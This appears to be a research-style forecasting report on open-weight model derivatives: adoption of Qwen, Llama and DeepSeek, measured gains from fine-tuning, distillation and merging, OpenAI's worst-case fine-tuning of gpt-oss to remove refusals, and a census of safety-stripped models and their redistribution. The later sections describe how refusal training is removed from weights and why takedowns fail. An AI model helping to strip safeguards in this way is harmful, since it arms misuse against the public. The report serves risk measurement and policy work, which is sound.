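The evidence that permissive licences attract developers is weaker than Hugging Face's explanation suggests. Mistral 7B had an Apache licence and lost its lead to Llama 3, whose custom licence was stricter. The Flux model with the most derivatives, FLUX.1-dev, was released under a non-commercial licence, while a sibling released at the same time had an Apache licence. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence but has few derivatives. Licences probably matter more to companies, and Chinese developers have an advantage there. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026, 81% had an Apache or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models that size.

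Developers probably build on the best model they can afford to train, and the top of a leaderboard doesn't show which model that is. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choose the best model by default. On Arena, where users compare anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. But that model was DeepSeek V3, and Qwen's share of derivatives had started rising three months earlier.

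Quality seems to have mattered more in image generation. People moved from SDXL to FLUX.1-dev even though FLUX.1-dev had a more restrictive licence and was harder to run and train, with 12 billion weights against SDXL's roughly 3.5 billion. It also had good timing, because Stability AI's own successor to SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, had disappointed many users two months earlier, and Civitai had temporarily barred it over its licence terms.

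Software support is hard to separate from popularity, because volunteers write much of it for models that are already popular. The AI Wire reports that Qwen itself had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. Support can still make a model the default choice when a tool comes with its own models. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics project, has 5,162 derivatives, nearly all fine-tunes, of 11 base models. Support explains little about which of the main language-model families developers build on, because all of them get it quickly.

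### DeepSeek and the gap between use and derivatives

People don't always build most on the models they use most, and DeepSeek is the strongest example. It has less than 6% as many derivatives as Qwen, even though its V3 and R1 models processed up to 75.6% of the text handled by OpenRouter's leading open models in June 2025. DeepSeek's share was still 31.1% in January 2026.

The most likely reason is R1's size. Fully fine-tuning it takes about 135 data-centre chips, while using it through a hosted service costs a fraction of a cent per question and doesn't require handling the weights. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion weights, so people who can run such large models do choose DeepSeek's. One of the smaller models DeepSeek released alongside R1, with 32 billion weights, has been downloaded 24.7 million times, almost exactly as many as R1.

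Meta's share on OpenRouter, by contrast, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, while Llama kept about 10% of new derivatives. (The OpenRouter data cover only each month's ten most used open models, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list.) Lambert and Brand say that the various measures of use are strongly correlated. That is true for countries, with Chinese models leading on every measure, but not for individual developers, which most forecasting questions are about. Heavy hosted use of a very large model is evidence of its quality but almost no evidence that thousands of people will fine-tune it.

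### American models built on Chinese weights

According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face found that most American open models above 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 started from Chinese ones. That count includes models that Americans fine-tuned, quantized, converted to another format or adapted to particular hardware. AMD alone uploaded large numbers of conversions without releasing an original model of that size. The share that involved new training could be much smaller. Americans released few original models of this size, mainly Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee's Trinity-Large.

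An earlier count, Lambert and Brand's *Latest open artifacts (#11)* (2025), avoids some of this problem because it covers only releases they thought worth recommending. They found that Western organisations had made about 60% of these releases, and that most of the Western ones relied on Chinese models, mainly Qwen. The next notable Chinese release will therefore probably have American derivatives, including some from companies.

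Commercial products are harder to count because companies rarely publish the weights or name the parent. The software company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its coding model, Composer 2, from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service that fine-tunes open-weight models for customers. Companies are using more open models. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, from Constellation Research, reports that open-weight models' share of text processed through Vercel, a gateway that connects applications to many models, rose from 28.4% on 24 June 2026 to 62% on 22 August. That figure covers only one gateway, and hosted use can grow without producing any derivatives, as DeepSeek's case shows.

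Patents may not reveal the hidden products. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies use the Chinese models in their papers. They suggest that legal review and political caution discourage companies from naming Chinese models in patents. Publication delay could also explain part of the gap. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most of those visible in mid-2026 would have been filed at the start of 2025 or earlier, when Qwen had only just become popular.

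### What researchers choose

Researchers name the models they use in their papers, so papers offer a check on the Hugging Face counts. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to remove those that only mentioned a model. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 in which researchers had used one. Many of these researchers tested a model without training it further, so the results measure which models they chose, not how many derivatives they made.

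Papers that rely on a single model family are the most useful for this purpose, because a paper that compares ten families will include almost any well-known one. In 2026, 44.0% of single-family papers used an open-weight family. Qwen accounted for 22.0% of all single-family papers, Llama for 8.6% and DeepSeek for 3.0%. Llama's share had peaked at 12.0% in 2025. Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in 2026, close to its 51% share of downloads.

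Dunivin also found that the choice depends heavily on where the authors work. After adjustment for other factors, Chinese open models appeared in 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation and 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. In the second group, other open models were twice as common, at 18.5%. Jin and colleagues concluded instead that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese models at similar rates. Dunivin's result is the better guide here because Dunivin separates use from mention and looks at papers where the authors had to pick one family.

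Qwen may therefore be a default for Chinese researchers but only one of several options elsewhere. If the same is true of people who upload derivatives, Qwen's overall share will depend partly on how many of them are in China. In that case, a forecast for a tool aimed at European or American users should give Llama, Gemma and Mistral more weight than the 69% implies.

### How long a default lasts

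The lead among language models has changed three times on record, from Llama 2 to Mistral in late 2023, from Mistral to Llama 3 in 2024, and from Llama to Qwen by May 2025 at the latest. Mistral and Llama 3 each led for roughly a year or less, and Qwen has led for between 19 months and about two years. The lead among image models has changed twice, but there are no reliable dates for those changes.

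Three changes in the 45 months since LLaMA leaked is a rate of 0.8 a year. If changes came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next twelve months would be 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%. But with only three events, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.17 to 2.3 a year, so the chance could be anywhere from 15% to 90%.

A different rule of thumb uses only how long the current default has lasted. Qwen has led for 20 months. If the present is a random moment in its time at the top, the chance that it leads for another 12 months is 20/(20 + 12), or about 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of a change. Neither estimate uses any information about the models themselves.

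Most of the evidence favours Qwen, since neither Mistral nor Meta ever had a lead as wide as 69% to 11%. A forecaster might reasonably go down to 20% for 2027, but not much lower, because Meta overtook Mistral within eight months of Mistral's 57% peak. The challengers have also started releasing the right kind of model for developers to build on. In August 2026 Meta and Nvidia each released one with about 30 billion weights, meant for people's own machines, and 凤凰网 reports that Meta's had 1.25 million downloads and Nvidia's 2.44 million by the November survey. The number of new fine-tunes of each over the next few months would be a better early warning of Qwen losing its lead than downloads or likes.

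## Judging what derivatives can do that the original could not

Most derivatives are worse than the official models they come from, and even the best usually beat them by only a few points on broad tests. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 models from four popular families and found that a model picked at random scored 11 to 18 points below the best official version. Forecasters still have to consider the exceptions, because anyone can download the best derivative. The size of the gain to expect depends on the method the derivative's maker used.

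### Four things that people call a new capability

When a derivative seems to have a new ability, the parent may already have had it but rarely shown it. Further training may have added the ability, or merging may have combined abilities from several models. Quantization may also have made an existing ability cheap enough for more people to use. A fair comparison gives the parent and the derivative the same prompts, tools and computing budget, though the details vary by case.

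| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The parent had the ability | Give both models many attempts at each problem | The parent also succeeds in some attempts |
| Training added it | Run the same test, with problems written after the training | The derivative solves problems that the parent never solves |
| Merging produced it | Split the same number of attempts among the models that went into the merge | The merge solves problems that none of them solves |
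| Quantization made it affordable | Fix the hardware or the budget, and include the best smaller model that fits | The copy does more within the limit, but no better than the parent without one |

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt and 92% for 256 attempts. It stays at zero for a problem the model can't solve at all.

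If the original model refuses every question on a topic, it scores zero regardless of its ability, so the comparison needs a version of the model that answers.

A quantized model should be compared with the original at a fixed budget, because an ordinary score doesn't account for its lower cost. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 20% of attempts, and a quantized copy solves it in 18% at a quarter of the cost. A user can make four attempts with the copy for the price of one with the original, which gives a 55% chance that at least one works. This helps only if the user can tell which attempt worked, for example by running the code.

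### Abilities the parent already had

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran the repeated-attempts test on models trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program checks the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that passed. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with their fine-tunes, using the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit.

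With one attempt per problem, the fine-tunes scored much higher than their parents, in one case by nearly 30 points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the parents caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a parent with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its fine-tune when each had 128 attempts. Training had made the fine-tune more reliable on problems the parent could already solve, but the fine-tune had lost some of the parent's rarer solutions.

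Luck could explain part of this, since a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 questions, the parent had produced at least one solution with sound reasoning.

Reinforcement learning is limited in what it can add to a model because it compares several attempts at a problem and favours those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they found twenty problems at the edge of what a model could solve and trained it on a stronger model's solutions before continuing with reinforcement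 learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the parents, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

Two of the three tests come from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting such a question right at least once in 256 attempts, so some of the measured reach may be luck. But all the models had the same chance to guess, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two methods.

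Most people have little use for an ability that appears once in 100 attempts, so a fine-tune that makes it dependable can matter a great deal to them. But people who can check answers automatically can use the ability from the day the parent model is released, by running many attempts and keeping the correct ones.

### Reasoning passed on from DeepSeek-R1

Distillation can give a model abilities that its parent lacked. For the smaller Qwen and Llama models that came out with R1, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples generated with R1, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For comparison, DeepSeek also took Qwen2.5's 32-billion-weight base model and trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. These are the percentages of problems that each version solved on the first attempt:

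| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation helped most where there was the most room to improve. The gains were also uneven across subjects, so someone who saw only the mathematics result would have badly overestimated the smallest distilled model. That model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9% of the AIME mathematics problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it scored lower than GPT-4o on science (33.8% to 49.9%) and programming (16.9% to 32.9%).

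A derivative maker may not need 800,000 examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that distillation with a small number of examples can beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) shows where a small set falls short, comparing DeepSeek's distilled models with Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on s1K, a set of 1,000 worked solutions. At 32 billion weights, the s1K model matched DeepSeek's on GPQA (60.1% against 59.6%) but scored only 36.7% on the AIME, where DeepSeek's scored 83.3%. At 1.5 billion weights, the s1K model was far behind even on easier mathematics, scoring 42.6% against 81.8%.

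The AIME figures are rough. The same comparison gives DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight model 36.7%, while DeepSeek reported 55.5% for it. Most of the comparison's AIME scores are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a single attempt at each of 30 questions. A score near 50% on so few questions has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

Researchers disagree about what the smaller model learns. Yue and colleagues think it picks up new patterns of reasoning, while *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) argues that it gains new knowledge. To separate the two, the paper tests a model trained only on a teacher's answers to questions that the parent could already solve. That model improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest, much as it would have under reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled model improved on both, but it had a very large training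 set, so the amount of data could explain the difference. If knowledge is what matters, forecasters should look at which subjects a teacher's published answers cover. A large set of mathematics solutions would then be little help in forecasting performance in chemistry.

Memorised test questions could also produce gains like these. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a check with Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024. The official chat version scored 7.9% on AIME 2024, and a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning scored 22.3%. On AIME 2025, whose questions didn't exist when Alibaba trained Qwen2-Math-7B, the scores were 4.6% and 18.1%. The gain is nearly the same on both tests, so memorisation is unlikely to explain it.

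### Merges, leaderboards and longer inputs

Merging has produced much smaller gains than its early reputation suggested. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models and twelve public fine-tunes of each. They merged random selections of two to twelve fine-tunes and ran the merged models on 16 standard tests.

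Only the oldest of the six methods, task arithmetic, reliably beat the parent and every fine-tune that went into the merge. It adds up the changes each fine-tune made to the parent's weights. If a weight is 0.20 in the parent, 0.23 in one fine-tune and 0.19 in another, the changes are +0.03 and −0.01, and the merge gets 0.22. Task arithmetic's average improvement across the tests was generally under 1%. A more elaborate method called TIES, which discards small and conflicting changes, stayed close to the parent's performance.

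The largest gain on any one test was 13%, for a small Llama model on a test of physical reasoning. But the twelve-model merges alone produced 384 results, across four models, six methods and 16 tests, and the best of that many will look impressive even if merging does very little.

Merges nevertheless reached the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 and 2024. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites these rankings as evidence that merges can surpass the models they combine. The rankings are weak evidence, because hobbyists could make many merges and submit only the best. Some fine-tunes had also been trained on test questions or close paraphrases of them. A merge retains part of what its parent models memorised, so its maker could benefit from contaminated data without knowing it. Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard's tests with harder ones in June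 2024, partly because of contamination, and retired the leaderboard in March 2025.

Testing both models on new questions of equal difficulty can show how much of a derivative's gain is real. Suppose a parent scores 62% on both the public test and a new one, while its derivative scores 80% on the public test and 65% on the new one. The derivative's real gain is 3 points, and the other 15 probably come from familiarity with the public test.

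Longer inputs were a more genuine improvement. The first LLaMA could read 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time. In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev and a group of Meta researchers separately found that they could raise this limit by rescaling the numbers that mark each token's position. To read 8,192 tokens, the software divides every position by four, so token 6,000 gets position 1,500, which is within the range used in LLaMA's training. A short fine-tune then helps the model adjust to the rescaled positions. Later versions of the trick worked fairly well without any fine-tuning, so the parent already had some of the ability. By mid-2024, Llama 3.1 could read about 128,000 tokens, and most people no longer needed a derivative to read long inputs.

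### How far the best descendants beat official models

Kahana and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how much derivatives improve on the original models. They compared models only within the same family, so each fine-tune cost the same to run as its official counterpart. The scores come from a random sample of 2,500 questions from several tests.

| Family | Best official model | Best fine-tune | Overall gain | Gain on GSM8K |
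|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 71.6 | 73.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 78.3 | 79.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.3 | 74.7 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 55.6 | 69.6 | 14.0 | 40.1 |

Mistral 7B is the oldest of the four and had by far the lowest official score, so it had the most room for improvement. The fine-tunes with the best GSM8K scores may be different from those with the best overall scores, so one model may not offer both gains. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, and many fine-tuning datasets include problems modelled on it.

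Luck probably accounts for some of the smaller gains. Suppose 100 fine-tunes are exactly as good as the official model, and each gets a different result from it on a tenth of the 2,500 questions. The best of them would still score about 1 to 1.5 points higher than the official model by chance. Both Qwen gains are close to that range.

Over 90% of the best fine-tunes lacked documentation of the abilities they excelled at, and few people had downloaded them. A forecaster who tests only the most popular derivatives can easily miss the most capable one.

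Jin and colleagues studied a broader set of models in June 2026, using results from the leaderboard's second version. They compared 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 derived models in three size classes: under 10 billion weights, 10 to 30 billion, and 30 billion or more. For each class, they plotted the best score anyone had reached by each month from April 2023 to March 2025. The best descendants repeatedly matched or beat the official models in every class. Their advantage was largest among small models and smallest among large ones.

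The results from Kahana and colleagues are a better basis for an allowance than those from Jin and colleagues, who plot the margins but don't state them in points. Jin and colleagues' comparison also favours the descendants, which had more than nine times as many chances to produce a top score. And because it pools all models of similar size, the best descendant may have a different parent from the official model it beat.

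A model's relatives can help predict its scores. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) uses leaderboard results for 2,934 models. Its method represents each model and each test question as a short list of numbers and uses these lists to calculate the chance of a correct answer. It fits the lists to known results while keeping those for a parent model and its derivatives similar.

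The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.719 for descendants of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.579 for all models together. The first figure means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in scores, but it comes from only 18 test models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. A high correlation also shows only that the method ranks models well, and its predictions of how many points a derivative will gain could still be wrong.

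The results for individual tests are more useful for forecasting. Within the Qwen family, predicting a model's score by averaging those of its close relatives gave a correlation of 0.612 on multi-step reasoning and 0.433 on graduate-level science, but only 0.175 on instruction-following. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a lot, while specialised knowledge stays closer to the parent's. A forecaster should therefore allow for larger gains in instruction-following than in specialised knowledge.

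### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the model's most dangerous derivatives itself. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 120-billion-weight version for biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

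For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss not to refuse, to search the web, and to answer questions from specialist datasets. It also had its o3 model insert errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. The resulting model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

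On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and adding web search. Much of the apparent new capability therefore came from knowledge the model already had or could look up.

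For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it still trailed o3. In simulated company networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so the training had no hidden ability to uncover. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. None of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four points.

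OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach its "High" risk threshold in either field. The company then went ahead with the release.

The study is a good precedent because it measured what derivatives could do. But its "worst case" is only the worst that OpenAI produced, using fairly small datasets and simple tools. Wallace and colleagues also didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they may have underestimated what people could already do without gpt-oss. That would make the release look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.

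Judging a model by how much it adds to what is already available can miss a danger that builds up over a series of releases, each of which adds very little. The comparison also goes out of date, because a later attacker can train gpt-oss on the outputs of stronger models than anyone had in 2025.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A 5-point gain may be far more impressive on one test than on another, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement.

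They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example uses GPT-3 models on school mathematics problems. Researchers fine-tuned a version with about 6 billion weights to solve the problems, then trained a second copy, the "verifier", to judge whether a solution was correct. The first model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the system chose the one the verifier rated highest. This system outscored a 175-billion-weight GPT-3 that had the fine-tuning but no verifier. All GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so training compute rises in proportion to size, and the larger model had used about 26 times as much. The verifier therefore improved performance by more than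 a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but using it this way raised the compute needed to answer a question 200-fold.

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Orca, a 13-billion-weight LLaMA model trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, is the closest case to today's derivatives. Davidson and colleagues estimate that its gain was worth about a tenfold increase in compute, with a range of roughly 4 to 24 times because the compute behind ChatGPT is uncertain.

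These figures are too high for forecasting what fine-tunes will add to a well-tuned modern model. The best fine-tune of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, where the official 7-billion-weight model was 6.2 points ahead of the official 3-billion one. If both sizes were trained on the same amount of text, the larger took about 2.3 times the compute. Assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the fine-tune's gain was equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.3^(5.5/6.2), or about 2.1. The same calculation for the overall scores gives a multiple of only 1.2. Most of the difference from the earlier figures is probably because Alibaba's official models already include much of what people had to add themselves in 2023.

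The unit can also mislead. If extra training compute barely helps on some test, even a small improvement will have an enormous compute-equivalent gain. For one combination of techniques on mathematics, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million, and they called some of their estimates implausibly high. They also expect diminishing returns from combining improvements, so two gains of 10 are unlikely to combine into a gain of 100. The measure doesn't work for tasks that a model can't do without tools, because no amount of extra training would match the improvement.

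### How much to allow for downstream gains

The following allowances are reasonable starting points for the best public derivative of a new language model. They are in percentage points above the best official model of the same size, with refusals set aside.

| Case | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Broad ability, well-tuned parent | up to 3 points |
| One targeted skill, well-tuned parent | 5 to 15 points |
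| Broad ability, older or lightly tuned parent | up to 15 points |
| One targeted skill, older or lightly tuned parent | up to 40 points |
| Merging alone | about 1 point |
| Quantization alone | none, or a small loss |

The first four rows are based mostly on gains that Kahana and colleagues measured in four model families with at most 8 billion weights. A forecaster should use the lower end for large models, where Jin and colleagues found a smaller advantage, and should assume no gain for the typical derivative. For quantized copies, a forecast should state what hardware they need, since they mainly make access cheaper.

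When a parent model's score is near 100%, it makes more sense to estimate what share of the remaining errors a fine-tune could remove than to allow for a fixed gain in points. A parent that scores 94%, for example, cannot gain 15 points. The best Llama fine-tune in the table raised its GSM8K score from 83.2% to 96.0%, which removed about three-quarters of the errors.

These allowances aren't safe for deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because ordinary tests may not measure the relevant skills. Developers can instead fine-tune the model for the dangerous task before release, as OpenAI did, and then add a margin for later improvements. Davidson and colleagues point to a policy Anthropic published in 2023, under which a model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and crossed the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

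The allowances fail most badly when someone finds a new training method or when a much better teacher appears. DeepSeek built R1 and R1-Zero on V3's base model, which it had published weeks earlier. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of that gain came from letting the model write much longer answers. A forecaster who had allowed 15 points for a targeted skill would have expected about 31%. Once R1's answers were public, anyone could train smaller models on them, so forecasts for those models also had to change.

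## Estimating the spread of versions without safety training

The allowances for downstream gains leave out refusals, but many people choose a derivative because it doesn't refuse. Developers train most chat models to decline requests such as writing malware, but people who download the weights can undo that training and post the result as a safety-stripped model. Someone will almost certainly do this to a popular language model. It is harder to forecast how many versions will follow, how long they will stay available and how many people will build something with them.

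### The 10a Labs census

The most detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, an AI security company. Its researchers found 17,727 repositories by searching Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and going through everything that 15 prolific accounts had posted. They then used GPT-5, a language model, to sort the repositories, and 30% were rejected as false matches. The remaining 12,360 date from January 2024 to early March 2026.

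| Type | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safety-stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

An "original" here is a model whose uploader removed the refusals. A compressed redistribution is a copy of an original, usually quantized by a different account.

Nobody checked GPT-5's labels against human judgement, so their error rate is unknown. If one in ten accepted repositories was mislabelled, the total would be about 1,200 too high. The search missed models whose uploaders avoided the usual keywords, and it didn't cover private repositories or other sites such as ModelScope.

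Two 2025 studies cited by 10a Labs found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reported more than 6,500 on the platform in July 2026. The lower figure isn't evidence of a decline, because it covers only models labelled with one of three terms, while the census searched for dozens.

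### The break in November 2025

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how language models work inside. Then a free program automated the job. According to 10a Labs, people posted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the program came out, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

A forecaster who extended the old rate from the end of October would have expected about 400 more originals by early March, but the real number was about 1,520. Error bars would not have helped much, because 95% of months would fall between about 70 and 108 if monthly counts varied only by chance around 89.

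The program may not account for the whole jump. In November it produced 132 originals, or 55.5% of that month's total, and its share in early 2026 was 54%. Applying the 54% share to the average of 338 leaves about 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier 89. Either the other methods were also spreading, or some people used the program without saying so. The second is plausible because 21% of all originals include no information about how they were made. The early counts also exclude any models that uploaders have since deleted, but deletions alone would explain the jump only if about three-quarters of the early models had been deleted.

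Automation also changed who does this work. The number of accounts that had posted an original grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. About half of the program's users stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning. One account worked through 72 base-model families in 79 days.

That account's output is a reason to doubt that the rate of 338 a month will last. A new tool lets people remove safety training from several years of existing models, but once they have worked through those, only new releases are left. The number of new base models, multiplied by the typical number of safety-stripped versions of each, may be a better basis for a forecast than the monthly rate.

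If the rate lasts, people will post about 4,060 originals in twelve months. If another jump of the same size comes halfway through, the total will be about 9,730. One jump in 26 months implies roughly a one-in-three chance of another in the next year, although a single jump is consistent with almost any frequency. A forecaster should give the two scenarios separately.

### Why removing a model does little

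Originals have an average of 2.4 compressed redistributions each. One producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each, while other producers' originals average fewer than two. The originals and the copies mostly come from different people. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, so deleting a producer's account usually leaves the copies in place.

If a site removed each listing with a 50% chance, independently of the others, a model with no copies would have a 50% chance of disappearing. A model with two copies has three listings, so its chance would be one in eight. But removals aren't independent, because many of the copies belong to the same accounts. Three accounts made 52% of the redistributions, and the largest made 36%. That account takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users about what to convert.

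10a Labs therefore calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply, where removal would have the most effect. But another of the three accounts had converted more than 26,000 models, of which the census counted only 364 as safety-stripped. Banning that account would mostly remove ordinary models, and someone else could quantize the safety-stripped ones again as long as the originals stayed online.

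The third has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says those models persist as copies elsewhere, but it doesn't report how many of the 936 a user could still find. The evidence for persistence comes more from how the supply is organised than from measurements of how many models survive. A forecaster could measure survival by saving a list of models now and checking in six months which have no working copy left.

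A model can stay available on one site after another removes it. In late November 2026, a researcher found five models on Hugging Face that carried a Windows trojan, two of them advertised as "uncensored". *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. One copy was still live on Ollama, a separate registry. Both sites had an unusually strong reason to act because these models endangered the people who downloaded them. Sites have less reason to agree on removing safety-stripped models, and they have already disagreed about deepfake adapters.

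### How Hugging Face applies its rules

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that answers every question is not necessarily designed for any of these, and the platform leaves most safety-stripped models up. In early October 2026 it removed a safety-stripped version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with strong hacking skills. The version's name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still offered another safety-stripped GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions. Other accounts were still openly advertising models for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one and not the others.

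One removal doesn't establish a pattern. But if removal depends on a model's stated purpose, an uploader can keep the same weights online by rewriting the description. Hugging Face is therefore much more likely to remove a particular model with "offensive" in its name than to ban all models whose safety training has been removed.

### Applications follow easy installation

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a safety-stripped model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as malicious by design and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Its definition of "malicious" includes fraud and any content that exploits the lack of safeguards, as well as hacking. The census lists 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so even if all of those were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must do something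 else.

Few of these applications are popular. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, which is an average of seven each.

People created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the jump in the number of models, so the jump can't have caused it. 10a Labs credits Ollama for the growth, because it lets a programmer install a model with one short command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models that Ollama offers by default is used in 499 applications, or 30% of the total. Only 109 applications use models from the producer whose work other accounts copied about 1,800 times, although those 109 have more than a third of all the stars.

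These shares are better evidence than the timing, because AI coding assistants also improved during 2025 and made applications of every kind easier to write. Comparing this growth with the growth in applications built on ordinary models would show how much of it is specific to models stripped of safety training. The data end too soon after November 2025 to show whether more models eventually lead to more applications. For now, a forecaster should give more weight to whether a model is in a popular registry than to how many versions of it exist.

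### Which parents people choose

Chinese models were the base for 1% of new safety-stripped repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The quarterly share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share of all new derivatives at 70% in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen dominates both counts and accounts for 80% of the Chinese-origin repositories in the census.

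Different counting rules explain part of the gap between the two shares. Two-thirds of the census consists of compressed redistributions, most of which Lambert and Brand leave out. Redistributors may also keep copying older Western models after most people have stopped fine-tuning them. Meta's Llama accounts for 52% of the Western-origin repositories with a known parent.

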